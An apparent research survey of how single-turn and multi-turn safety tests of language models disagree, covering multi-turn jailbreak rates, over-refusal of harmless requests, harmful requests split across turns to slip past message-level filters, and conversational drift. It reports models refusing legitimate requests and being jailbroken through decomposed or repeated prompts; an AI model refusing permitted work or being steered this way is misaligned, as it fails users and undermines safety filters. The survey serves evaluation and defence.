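| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98 | 43.47 |
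| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 |

Nova 2 Lite and the version of Grok without reasoning failed at almost the same rate on single prompts, but in multi-turn attacks Nova 2 Lite had the lowest failure rate and that version of Grok had the highest. All three of Amazon's Nova models did much better in multi-turn attacks. A company that rejected models failing on 5% or more of single prompts would have kept GPT-5.4, which failed in nearly a quarter of multi-turn attacks, and rejected Nova 2 Lite.

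The single-prompt scores still gave some indication of multi-turn behaviour. The five Claude models scored below 4% on single prompts and no higher than 16.2% in multi-turn attacks, so the company's rule would at least have excluded the two worst results. Grok was safer in both tests with reasoning switched on, when the model works through a problem before answering, but its rate fell by only 10 points on single prompts, compared with 45 points in multi-turn attacks.

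Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in persuading customers that the usual safety scores are not enough. Conley and Chang acknowledge several limits. They chose many of the prompts because they were hard for models to resist, so the rates don't show how often models cause harm in real use. They didn't recheck existing verdicts about which attacks had succeeded. They also tested the models without the standing instructions and filters that a finished product might have. Chang told Help Net Security that such safeguards reduce the risk without eliminating it (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*).

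The same article describes an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, in which multi-turn rates were two to ten times the single-turn rates. The Nova results show that this pattern is not general. They also suggest that the single-turn and multi-turn attacks differed in more than length, since there is no obvious reason for conversation alone to make a model so much safer.

### How well the rankings agree

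Researchers often compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ models without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that one says nothing about the other.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, wrote 715 single prompts and 100 four-turn conversations about risks to Chinese teenagers and tested 13 open models on them. A judge model scored the replies from −2 (clearly making the risk worse) to +2 (safe and helpful). The correlation between single-prompt and conversation scores was 0.732, but some models changed rank. InternLM2.5-20B came first on single prompts and third in conversations, GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third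 to eighth.

In one of the conversations, a teenager believes that a livestreamer will value them only if they send expensive gifts. By the third message, they have borrowed money from a classmate and secretly spent family money. In the last message, they mention only that the stream starts again tonight and that they want to send more gifts to regain their place on the fan leaderboard. A model given only this message might reasonably offer general advice about spending, and could not know about the borrowed money.

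With only 13 models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. The judge also gave a lower score than the one human who checked its work in 38 of their 40 disagreements. This matters less for the rankings if the judge was equally harsh on every model. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing the average score for prompts with the average for conversations, because the two sets contain different cases.

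Even within the single-turn test, a good average did not reliably mean good scores on particular risks. InternLM2.5-20B had the best average but received negative scores on 12 of the 15 prompts about meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person. Single-turn and multi-turn scores may therefore disagree partly because the tests cover different topics.

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) avoided this problem by taking both scores from the same conversations. In each of its 500 scenarios, a user describes a serious illness, says they intend to treat themselves and asks for guidance about medicines. Two fixed follow-up messages pursue the same aim. The researchers ranked eight models by how often the first reply was unsafe, and again by how often a conversation that began safely later became unsafe. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.810, and four of the 28 pairs of models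 changed order.

Correlations of this size are useful for separating strong models from weak ones, but less so for choosing among the leaders.

### A tutor that gets the facts right

A model can also become safer in one respect and less safe in another, which a single ranking would not show. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry, using 3,135 single-turn questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns.

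Most of the harms studied are harms to learning. For example, a student solving $3x+5=20$ asks whether $x=2$. A good tutor might suggest putting 2 into the equation to check. A tutor that replies that $x=5$ and shows every step is correct, but leaves the student nothing to work out.

Averaged over all types of harm, the rate was about 6 points higher in conversations than on single questions in physics and chemistry, and 11 points higher in mathematics. These averages combine very different changes:

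| Type of harm | Single-turn rate (%) | Multi-turn rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive, such as doing the student's thinking (physics) | 73.57 | 85.89 |
| Cognitive, such as doing the student's thinking (mathematics) | 72.59 | 87.33 |
| Relationship with the tutor, such as dependence or excessive trust (all subjects) | 17.7 | 77.8 |
| Informational, such as invented or misleading explanations (all subjects) | 60.52 | 11.90 |

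In single-question tests, false information appeared to be a much bigger problem than dependence on the tutor, but in conversations dependence was the bigger problem.

Hazra and colleagues suggest that the extra context helped models stay factually accurate. This is plausible, but the single questions differed from the conversations, which the researchers had designed to lead gradually towards a particular harm. The single questions may simply have been more likely to produce false statements. A dependent relationship is also hard to show in one exchange, so a low single-turn rate may partly reflect how little evidence the judges had.

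The single-turn scores could be misleading, as they were for GPT-5 mini. In physics, its average single-turn harm rate, with the 11 types of harm weighted equally, was about 34%, by far the lowest of any model. In conversation the average rose to 74%, and six of the other ten models had lower averages. Its rate of informational harm fell from 4% to zero, while harm to motivation rose from 33% to 98%.

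### When a user explains a harmless purpose

Single-turn tests can also make a model look less helpful than it would be in conversation. Suppose someone asks how people impersonate a celebrity on social media, and the model refuses. Many users would then explain why they asked, for example that they are taking a marketing course. A single-turn test of over-refusal records a failure before the user can explain, so it can't distinguish a model that would then help from one that would keep refusing.

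Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, studied this with 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. For each request, they made a checklist of harmless information that the user needed, averaging 18 items. They then measured the share of the checklist that each of 14 models provided. The conversations had two to six turns and averaged four. (Zheng and colleagues count each message as a turn, so they describe the range as four to twelve.)

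| What the user did | Share of needed information provided, lowest to highest model (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Sent the request alone | 10.5 to 37.6 |
| Stated the harmless purpose in the same message | 25.2 to 72.1 |
| Continued the conversation without explaining | 15.3 to 49.6 |
| Explained the purpose during the conversation | 37.0 to 75.2 |

The models evidently had more useful information than they first gave. GPT-OSS-120B was the least helpful on the first message, providing 10.5% of what the user needed, but reached 52.5% after the user explained their purpose. Thirteen of the 14 models provided more over a conversation in which the user explained their purpose than in a single reply to a message that already stated it.

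That last comparison favours conversation because the checklist counts information from every reply, so a model that provides different items in four replies will score higher than one that can answer only once. The conversations without an explanation are a fairer comparison, since they were equally long on average. Models provided much less information in those, so the explanation itself mattered.

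People who complained about a refusal without giving a reason tended to get less useful replies, and the replies were no safer. Explaining the purpose of the request worked much better. A test in which the simulated user only argues could therefore overstate how often a model keeps refusing people who explain their requests.

The extra help had a cost in safety. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as harmful if any reply scored at least 4 on a five-point scale of harmfulness. The share of harmful conversations rose for every model, but by very different amounts:

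| Model | Harmful after first reply (%) | Harmful at any point in a conversation with an explanation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.4 | 65.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B looked similarly safe after one reply. Once users explained themselves, Qwen3-Next-80B became the most helpful model in the study, but nearly two thirds of its conversations included a harmful reply. Claude Haiku 4.5's share of useful information rose from 20.2% to 49.9%, with a much smaller increase in harm.

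When users explained their purpose, conversations reached similar average levels of harmfulness whether the model had first refused firmly, helped a little or helped a lot. A single-turn test that rewards firm refusals may therefore favour a model that gives a harmful answer two messages later.

These users' purposes were harmless because the researchers had assigned them. A deployed model can't verify what a user tells it, and someone with bad intentions could offer the same explanation. The best response is often to give the information that serves the harmless purpose and omit what would mainly help someone do harm. Zheng and colleagues measure both, so their benchmark doesn't reward a model simply for believing the user.

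### Whether conversations just allow more attempts

The main objection to studies like Cisco's is that a conversation gives an attacker several chances. Chouldechova and colleagues' warning about comparing one try with hundreds applies here, and *MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly notes that when multi-turn attacks are compared with each other, a higher success rate may reflect "simply a larger search budget". If the extra tries were the whole explanation, single-turn scores might predict multi-turn rates quite well once we adjusted for the number of tries.

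Suppose every try has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The Cisco results allow a rough check. Over five independent tries, Claude Opus 4.5's single-prompt rate of 2.19% would become 10.5%, close to the 11.16% that Conley and Chang measured. GPT-5.4's rate of 2.74% would become 13.0%, about half of the measured 24.68%.

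The figure of five is an assumption. Conley and Chang report about 4.8 attacks per conversation, but they count success per attack and don't give the number of turns in an attack. We can instead calculate how many independent tries would raise each model's single-prompt rate to its multi-turn rate.

| Model | Predicted with five tries (%) | Measured (%) | Tries needed to match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
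| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.5 | 11.16 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0 | 24.68 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.6 | 23.50 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.2 | 73.35 | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 87.6 | 88.30 | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 74.6 | 43.47 | 2.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 87.5 | 7.89 | 0.2 |
| Nova Lite | 99.4 | 28.87 | 0.3 |
| Nova Micro | 99.5 | 30.85 | 0.4 |

The objection fits some models surprisingly well. Matching the measured rate takes between five and six tries for three of them, and only slightly more for Gemini 3 Pro. But no single number of tries fits the whole group. Ten would bring GPT-5.4 to 24.3%, almost exactly its measured rate, but would raise Claude Opus 4.5 to 19.9%, far above its own.

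The Nova models would need less than one try, which is impossible. Extra tries cannot reduce the chance of at least one success, so something else must have lowered their rates, probably the choice of prompts. If the choice of prompts could move a model's rate by 30 points, the close matches for other models may be coincidences.

The formula also assumes that every prompt is equally likely to succeed. In practice some prompts are much harder for a model to resist than others. If prompt $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ and the average is $\bar p$, then repeating each of $n$ prompts $k$ times gives an expected success rate between two limits:

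$$\bar p \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

If we repeated each of Cisco's single prompts five times, we would expect GPT-5.4's failure rate to land between 2.74% and 13.0%. It would reach 13.0% only if all the prompts were equally difficult, and would stay at 2.74% if the model always failed on the same prompts and never on the rest. Because the rate could fall below 13.0%, the model's multi-turn rate is harder to explain by repetition alone, although an attacker who learns from each reply can do better than one who repeats the same message.

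Zheng and colleagues' data provide a better check because they compare conversations of the same length, in which the models had equally many chances to produce a harmful reply. Averaged over the 14 models, the highest harmfulness score in a conversation was about 1.5 points above the first reply's score when users explained their purpose, and 0.65 points above it when they didn't. Extra chances could explain at most 0.65 points of the larger increase, and the rest must have depended on what the users said.

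### What happens when testers repeat the same prompt

The most direct way to examine the objection is to send the same prompt many times, each time in a new conversation. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 unmodified harmful requests and Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, using an ordinary setting for how much the model's replies vary. The paper's stricter judge found no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 replies per request it found at least one success for half of the requests.

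A small chance of failure on each reply is enough to produce this large change. If every request had the same chance of failure, a rate of about 0.7% per reply would give a 50% chance of at least one failure in 100 replies. A tester who saw one safe reply to each request would have been unlikely to detect that rate.

The result could also come partly from the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless replies would produce the same result for a perfectly safe model. In what they call an informal check, Nguyen and colleagues looked at the replies themselves and estimated that 42% of the requests had succeeded at least once, so most of the judge's successes were probably real. A much cruder judge, which only checked for refusal phrases, counted a success for every request, partly because it classed incoherent text as a harmful answer.

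Chouldechova and colleagues had a similar result with another version of the same test. They sampled 50 replies from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of 160 undisguised requests, using a setting that makes replies unusually varied, and the judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. Other researchers had reported success rates of 31% for one reply to the same requests, and below 60% for most of the special attacks they tried on that model, even with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an attack that looks sophisticated may work no better than repeating the undisguised request.

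Chouldechova and colleagues also found that making replies more varied could leave the average success rate for one reply almost unchanged, at around 20%, while greatly increasing the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 replies. This happened because more requests gained a small chance of success, while the chance fell for others. Two versions of a model with the same single-turn score can therefore behave very differently when users repeat a request, even if each attempt starts a new conversation.

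Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared several models on about 90 prompts. Models with similar scores after three replies per prompt sometimes had substantially different failure rates when he collected more replies. He counts gibberish as a failure along with harmful replies, so his rates measure general reliability, not just safety. Still, single-turn tests that collect more replies per prompt may find some of the failures that researchers attribute to conversation.

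### Failure rates at each turn

Jamil and Schmitt tested eight models on all 500 of their medical scenarios, giving 4,000 conversations. The rate of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. Repetition alone should have left the rate roughly the same at every turn. They also set the models to vary their replies as little as possible, where the developer allowed it, which makes chance an even less likely explanation.

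At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of conversations. Three independent tries at the first-turn rate would give 60.1%, so a tester who looked only at the total might conclude that extra tries explained most of the problem. The separate rates for each turn make that explanation much less convincing.

Of the conversations that began safely, 53.7% failed at the second turn, and 61.4% failed at the second or third. This is more than we would expect if the follow-up messages were only extra tries. In that case, these conversations should fail at the second turn no more often than average, and probably less often, since they include the cases that models handle well. Grok 4.3 did best, failing later in 24.4% of the conversations it had begun safely, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 96.2%.

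The judge model's labels agreed with those of two physicians on 94.3% of a sample of 1,200 replies, so judging errors are unlikely to explain a rise of this size. Later replies were less safe, but some of the follow-up messages put the question in a more general or hypothetical way, and models might have answered that wording just as readily at the start of a conversation. The results therefore don't show how much of the change came from the conversation history and how much from the new wording.

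Other studies also found worse results at later turns or in longer conversations. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical conversations in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 at the first turn to 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third. *SafeMT* (2025) tested models that process images as well as text, using conversations of up to eight turns, and found more harmful replies in the longer ones. Models also scored lower on DistressBench's multi-turn cases than on its single-turn ones. In tests where the script makes the user more demanding over time, though, the increasing demands account for part of any rise in failures.

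*MultiBreak* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful aims, allowing one attempt at each. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. This is closer to a fair comparison, but one six-turn attempt still involves six messages. The benchmark also grouped its conversations by how many turns a successful attack had needed, which may have favoured the longer ones.

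*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) argues that random variation in replies does not cause the higher failure rate in conversation. Its evidence includes similar results on a second set of harmful requests. These results make a fluke less likely, but they can't separate the effect of conversation history from the effect of extra tries, because both effects would appear with either set.

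Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving every method the same number of replies. For a three-turn conversation, a tester could put the whole request and all the relevant facts into one message, collect three separate replies, and compare how likely at least one unsafe reply is there and in the conversation. The same judge would need to see the same facts both times. Zheng and colleagues came close to this when they put the user's purpose into the first message, but they compared one reply to that message with an average of four in conversation.

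## Harmful requests spread across several turns

When a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, the purpose becomes visible only to someone who reads the questions together.

A harmless example has the same structure. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about hiring a small hall, then about a cake for thirty people, and later about keeping a secret from their husband. They are probably planning a surprise party, though they never mention one.

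### What a filter needs to read

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a split request formally. Let $g$ be the harmful goal and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ the user's requests. Then

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models g \quad\text{and}\quad q_i \not\models g \ \text{ for every } i,$$

which means that the requests achieve the goal together but none achieves it alone.

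Developers often protect a chatbot with a filter, a separate program that blocks unsafe messages. A filter that reads one message at a time must treat identical messages identically, whatever came before them. If someone splits a harmful request into messages that each look harmless, the filter can stop it only by blocking at least one of those messages for every user. A model that refuses based only on the latest message has the same problem.

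*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) shows that if each exchange leaks at most $\varepsilon$ of information about a forbidden answer, the guaranteed limit for $k$ exchanges is $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for the dependence between them. Ten replies could therefore each stay within the limit for a single reply and together reveal ten times that amount.

A judge has to read the messages in order and assess what they accomplish together. *TRACE* (2026) adapts Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 to do this by giving it the whole conversation, with instructions to consider where the requests are heading and to flag even a benign-looking message if the conversation is moving towards harm. Image generators need similar checks. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) concludes that checking a single prompt or picture is not enough when the hateful meaning lies in the story as a whole.

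### The experiment of 2024

Zhou and colleagues divided each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench by hand into milder questions, an average of 2.43 per request. They put the questions to five commercial models of the time, and GPT-4 judged whether each whole conversation was harmful. For comparison, they also sent the models each original request and, separately, its milder questions merged into one prompt. Two other judges, Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, scored the conversations but not the merged prompts.

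| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge (%) | Merged questions, GPT-4 judge (%) | Conversation, GPT-4 judge (%) | Conversation, Llama Guard (%) | Conversation, moderation service (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 17.53 | 56.06 | 13.56 | 9.51 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 9.61 | 38.95 | 8.54 | 0.00 |
| Claude 1 | 0.00 | 12.87 | 49.17 | 12.61 | 4.75 |
| Claude 2 | 0.00 | 5.79 | 22.77 | 13.69 | 0.00 |
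| Gemini Pro | 0.57 | 21.65 | 81.00 | 19.72 | 14.30 |

According to the GPT-4 judge, dividing a request led to more harmful answers even without a conversation. The models almost never gave harmful answers to the direct requests, but did so for 6% to 22% of the merged prompts. Asking the questions over several turns produced rates three to four times as high as those for the merged prompts. Some of that increase may come from the extra attempts.

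Zhou and colleagues say that the earlier replies were mostly borderline and that the last one combined the harmful material. A filter that checked each reply separately might therefore have caught some of these conversations, even if every question had passed.

### Three judges, three answers

The judges' results differed widely. Of the 520 conversations with GPT-4, the GPT-4 judge flagged about 200 as harmful, Llama Guard flagged 44, and the moderation service flagged none. Their rankings of the five models also differed, with Claude 2 the safest according to the GPT-4 judge but the second least safe according to Llama Guard.

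Llama Guard probably missed many harmful requests that were spread across several turns. It accepts whole conversations, but Inan, Upasani and colleagues trained it on single exchanges (*Llama Guard*, 2023). They took the opening prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming transcripts, discarded the later turns, and had a model write new replies. This training gave the filter little opportunity to learn how questions that look harmless individually can together make a harmful request.

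The GPT-4 judge may have counted too many texts as harmful. It was instructed to decide whether a text was potentially harmful to readers or society, a description that could fit a fairly general discussion of crime. Zhou and colleagues read some of the conversations and concluded that GPT-4 was better at detecting harm hidden in context, but that informal check can't settle a disagreement this large.

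The GPT-4 judge rated 38.95% of GPT-4's conversations harmful, while Llama Guard rated only 8.54% harmful, so at least one of them made many errors. If 38.95% is the true rate, Llama Guard caught at most 22% of the harmful conversations. If the true rate is 8.54%, the GPT-4 judge wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones.

The finding that divided requests can get harmful answers is fairly secure, because even Llama Guard flagged at least 8.5% of each model's conversations. The size of the problem is much less certain. The evidence that dividing a request across a conversation was worse than merging it into one prompt also depends entirely on the GPT-4 judge, which may have been more likely to flag a long transcript than a single reply.

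### When a later message refers back

*CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 1,400 questions in 14 categories of harm to test harmful requests that depend on coreference, such as asking how to make "it". It used GPT-4 to turn single harmful prompts into three-turn dialogues and tested five small open models on both versions.

They report attack success rates from 13.9% to 56%, but these are not the share of attempts that got a harmful answer. The researchers had GPT-4 score how harmless the replies were, and defined success by the decrease from the single prompt to the dialogue. A separate model classified replies as harmful or harmless, and its verdicts are easier to interpret:

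| Model | "Attack success rate" (%) | Harmful replies, single prompt (%) | Harmful replies, dialogue (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 31.6 | 34.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 2 | 56.0 | 14.5 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3 | 30.5 | 34.9 | 11.0 |
| ChatGLM3 | 15.2 | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| Mistral | 13.9 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

Dialogue made three of the five models less safe and two safer. The average share of harmful replies rose only from 21.6% to 26.5%. Llama 3's share fell by two thirds, yet its "attack success rate" is 30.5%. Yu, Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 refused more often in dialogue, and that the extra context sometimes helped models avoid an unsafe answer.

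When the researchers also told Mistral to work out what the reference meant and rewrite the question before answering, its rate of harmful replies fell from 15.3% to 12.9%. A general instruction to answer safely lowered it more, to 10.4%, so losing track of the reference was probably not Mistral's main problem. Both instructions made its answers less helpful.

### Does the turn boundary matter?

Research from 2025, which Kim (2026) summarizes in *Defensive M2S*, found that multi-turn attempts condensed into one prompt can succeed as often as the originals, or more often. Zhou and colleagues had found that their questions succeeded less often when merged. The studies used different models and combined the messages in different ways, so neither result shows that a multi-turn conversation is always more or always less dangerous than a single prompt.

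The combined content may matter more than the breaks between turns. Kim's own experiments give this idea some support. He trained filters on condensed conversations that kept only the user's messages, about 5% of the original text. Qwen3Guard, a filter from Alibaba, then caught 93.8% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 54.9% after training on full conversations. The users' messages evidently contained enough information to identify most of the attacks. But Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell from 75.1% to 24.1% with the same change, so filters don't reliably learn to use that information.

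If the risk comes from the combined content of the turns, researchers can test some of it with long single prompts. A benchmark could present each case both as a single prompt and as a conversation. A model that gave harmful help in both would have a problem handling the content, while one that did so only in conversation would have a problem that single prompts miss.

Merging the turns into one prompt removes two things that a test may need. A merged prompt can't include a question the user thought of only after reading an answer. It also gives a message-level filter the complete request at once, so a filter that blocks the merged prompt might still pass each piece sent separately.

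### Detecting the request from the whole conversation

Pramod and colleagues compared filters that read different amounts of a conversation. They used transcripts in which a user gives an AI agent a harmful task in three to thirteen steps, and transcripts of similar but harmless tasks. The filters below all used the same model, and the researchers set each one to flag no more than 10% of the harmless transcripts.

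| What the filter read | What it judged | Harmful transcripts caught (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78.4 |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 94.3 |
| The whole conversation so far | The purpose of the tasks together | 95.6 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the amount of history. Reading the history cut the share of missed cases from about 22% to 6%.

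The message-level filter still did surprisingly well, probably because it checked what the agent wrote rather than what the user asked. When an agent drafts an email to steal passwords, for example, the harm is visible in the draft. But *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues for checking the user's messages before the model answers, since someone may already have seen or copied a harmful reply by the time a filter catches it.

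Steps that look harmless are harder to catch from the requests alone. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on descriptions of 2,653 harmful tasks for agents. The filters flagged 0.9% to 4.1% of the tasks when they read only the first step, and 15% to 27% when they read all the steps together. The 27% came from Llama Guard 3, which makes it more plausible that the original Llama Guard missed most of the harmful conversations in the 2024 experiment.

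That comparison slightly understates the performance of message-level filters, which would normally check every step, not just the first. If Llama Guard 3 had a 4.1% chance of flagging each step independently, it would flag 11.8% of tasks after three checks. It flagged 22.0% when given the first three steps together, so combining the steps seems to help more than checking three times would.

### False alarms

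A filter that reads more of a conversation can also raise more false alarms. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, the filter that judged the overall purpose usually raised its first flag before the agent had done anything harmful. With most of the models used as filters, the filters that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent immediately refused. One model wrote all the agents' messages in the benchmark, so the rates may differ in real conversations.

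Even the 10% limit on false alarms would be far too high for a popular chatbot. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are harmful. The best filter in the table would catch about 96 of them but would also flag nearly 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

Filters can fail much less often when they look for a narrow kind of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system checked prompts and replies separately, while its replacement judged each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the old system and two in 226,000 against the new one, less than half the rate.

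The first replacement's lower failure rate could be luck, because there were so few failures. At the old rate, we would expect about four failures in 226,000 attempts, and would see two or fewer about a fifth of the time. A later version that also read replies in context had five failures in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as the first replacement. That makes luck less likely, though the testers' questions and rewards had changed by then. Anthropic's final version flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

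Other detectors cover a wider range of attacks. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the security company Zscaler that summarizes each turn and then looks for patterns across turns. On 14,038 conversations, it had half the false-alarm rate of Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative tested. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.94, compared with about 0.87 for Claude.

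### Requests spread over separate conversations

Even a model that reads a whole conversation will miss warning signs that came in an earlier one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short, temporary notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to another. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to consider earlier messages when interpreting a request.

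In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe replies increased by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries, which suggests that the extra caution didn't noticeably affect everyday use.

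When OpenAI's automated systems flag possible planning of violence, trained staff review the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). This context can help them tell whether a user is dangerous, but it requires people to read private conversations. OpenAI limits the safety summaries to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and says it may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where a request split across several turns could also do serious damage.

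## Changes in a model's behaviour as a conversation goes on

A chatbot can also start to behave badly several turns into a conversation with someone who isn't trying to misuse it. Researchers have suggested four main reasons for this.

From the second turn onwards, a model's input includes its own earlier replies, so one flattering reply may make another more likely. Instructions from the start of the conversation may lose influence as more text follows them. The user's opinions and mood may shape the answers. Early mistakes may also persist. For example, a chatbot that recommends ibuprofen before the user mentions taking warfarin may keep recommending it afterwards.

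The strongest evidence is about how users' opinions and a model's own earlier replies affect its behaviour, because researchers have changed both and measured the result. There is much less evidence about whether instructions lose their influence as a conversation goes on.

### Acting more like a person

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large for 14 behaviours that can lead people to treat a chatbot as a person. These include claiming to have feelings or a body, expressing empathy and using the word "I". A copy of Gemini played a friendly user in five-turn conversations about friendship, life coaching, careers and everyday planning. In one opening message, a user who feels burnt out remembers childhood as more fun and asks what the chatbot liked doing as a kid.

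For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn. A single-turn test would have missed all of those. But the figure doesn't show that the models became more human-like as they went on. Suppose a behaviour has the same chance $p$ of appearing in every reply. Among five-turn conversations where it appears at all, the share where it first appears after turn 1 is

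$$1-\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^5}$$

Suppose a behaviour has the same independent probability $p$ of appearing at each turn of a five-turn conversation. Among conversations where it appears, it first appears after turn 1 in 76% when $p$ is 10%, and in 57% when $p$ is 40%. A constant rate could therefore explain why most first appearances came after turn 1, although the opening messages were meant to elicit these behaviours, so we might have expected more of them at turn 1.

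Human-like replies tended to follow one another, most strongly for rarer behaviours such as claiming to have feelings or a body. We would expect this if models continue their own patterns. However, a user who keeps asking personal questions could have the same effect, and the researchers did not edit any replies to tell the two explanations apart.

In an experiment with 1,101 people, each participant talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini, one instructed to show human-like behaviours often and the other rarely. On average, participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. The behaviours evidently affect how people see a chatbot, but the experiment didn't test whether that impression grows from turn to turn.

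### The same settings at four lengths

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. The researchers created 1,300 settings, each with a user, a companion character and a situation. They ran every setting with each model at four conversation lengths, starting a new dialogue each time. The table shows the share of dialogues that a judge model labelled unsafe.

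| Turns | Average of ten models (%) | GPT-5.6 Luna (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.80 | 1.24 | 23.02 |
| 3 | 19.71 | 3.50 | 40.49 |
| 5 | 25.08 | 5.09 | 51.30 |
| 7 | 28.14 | 5.39 | 57.91 |

The users, characters and situations were the same at every conversation length, so they can't explain the rise in failures, but the extra chances to fail could. If Qwen3-32B had seven independent chances to fail, each at its one-turn rate, its failure rate would be 84%, well above the 57.91% that Liao and colleagues measured. Of the ten models, only MiniMax-M3 failed more often over seven turns than this calculation predicts, and the difference was slight (18.45% against 17.0%).

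Of the seven-turn dialogues that became unsafe, 16% did so at turn 1, 40% at turns 2 or 3, 28% at turns 4 or 5, and 16% at turns 6 or 7. If the risk had been the same at every turn, turn 1 would have had the largest share of any single turn, because no dialogue had failed before it. Turns 2 and 3 averaged 20%, so the risk rose early on.

The simulated user may have caused that rise. Its instructions were to press for a particular harmful behaviour, and it seems to have pressed less hard at first when it had more turns. Only about 4.6% of all seven-turn dialogues failed at the first reply, less than half the 9.80% for one-turn dialogues. Liao and colleagues kept the settings the same across lengths, but the pressure in the opening message probably differed. We can also learn little from their results about users who apply no pressure.

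### Questions that arrive in pieces

For people looking for information, the most common problem is probably a wrong answer. People often don't state everything that matters in their first question, as Taylor observed of library users. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models perform when this happens.

The researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including maths, programming and summarizing documents. One maths problem is about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and who wants 60. In the conversation version, the simulated user first asks only how long the boy will need to get ready for a snowball fight, then reveals one further fact per turn. The researchers ran each instruction ten times with each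 of 15 models, in three formats: the original instruction, all the pieces listed in one message, and one piece per turn.

Scores were 39% lower on average when the pieces arrived one at a time. Listing them in a single message lowered scores by only about 5%, so the new wording explains little of the loss. Extra attempts can't explain it either. The conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so more attempts could only have raised the score.

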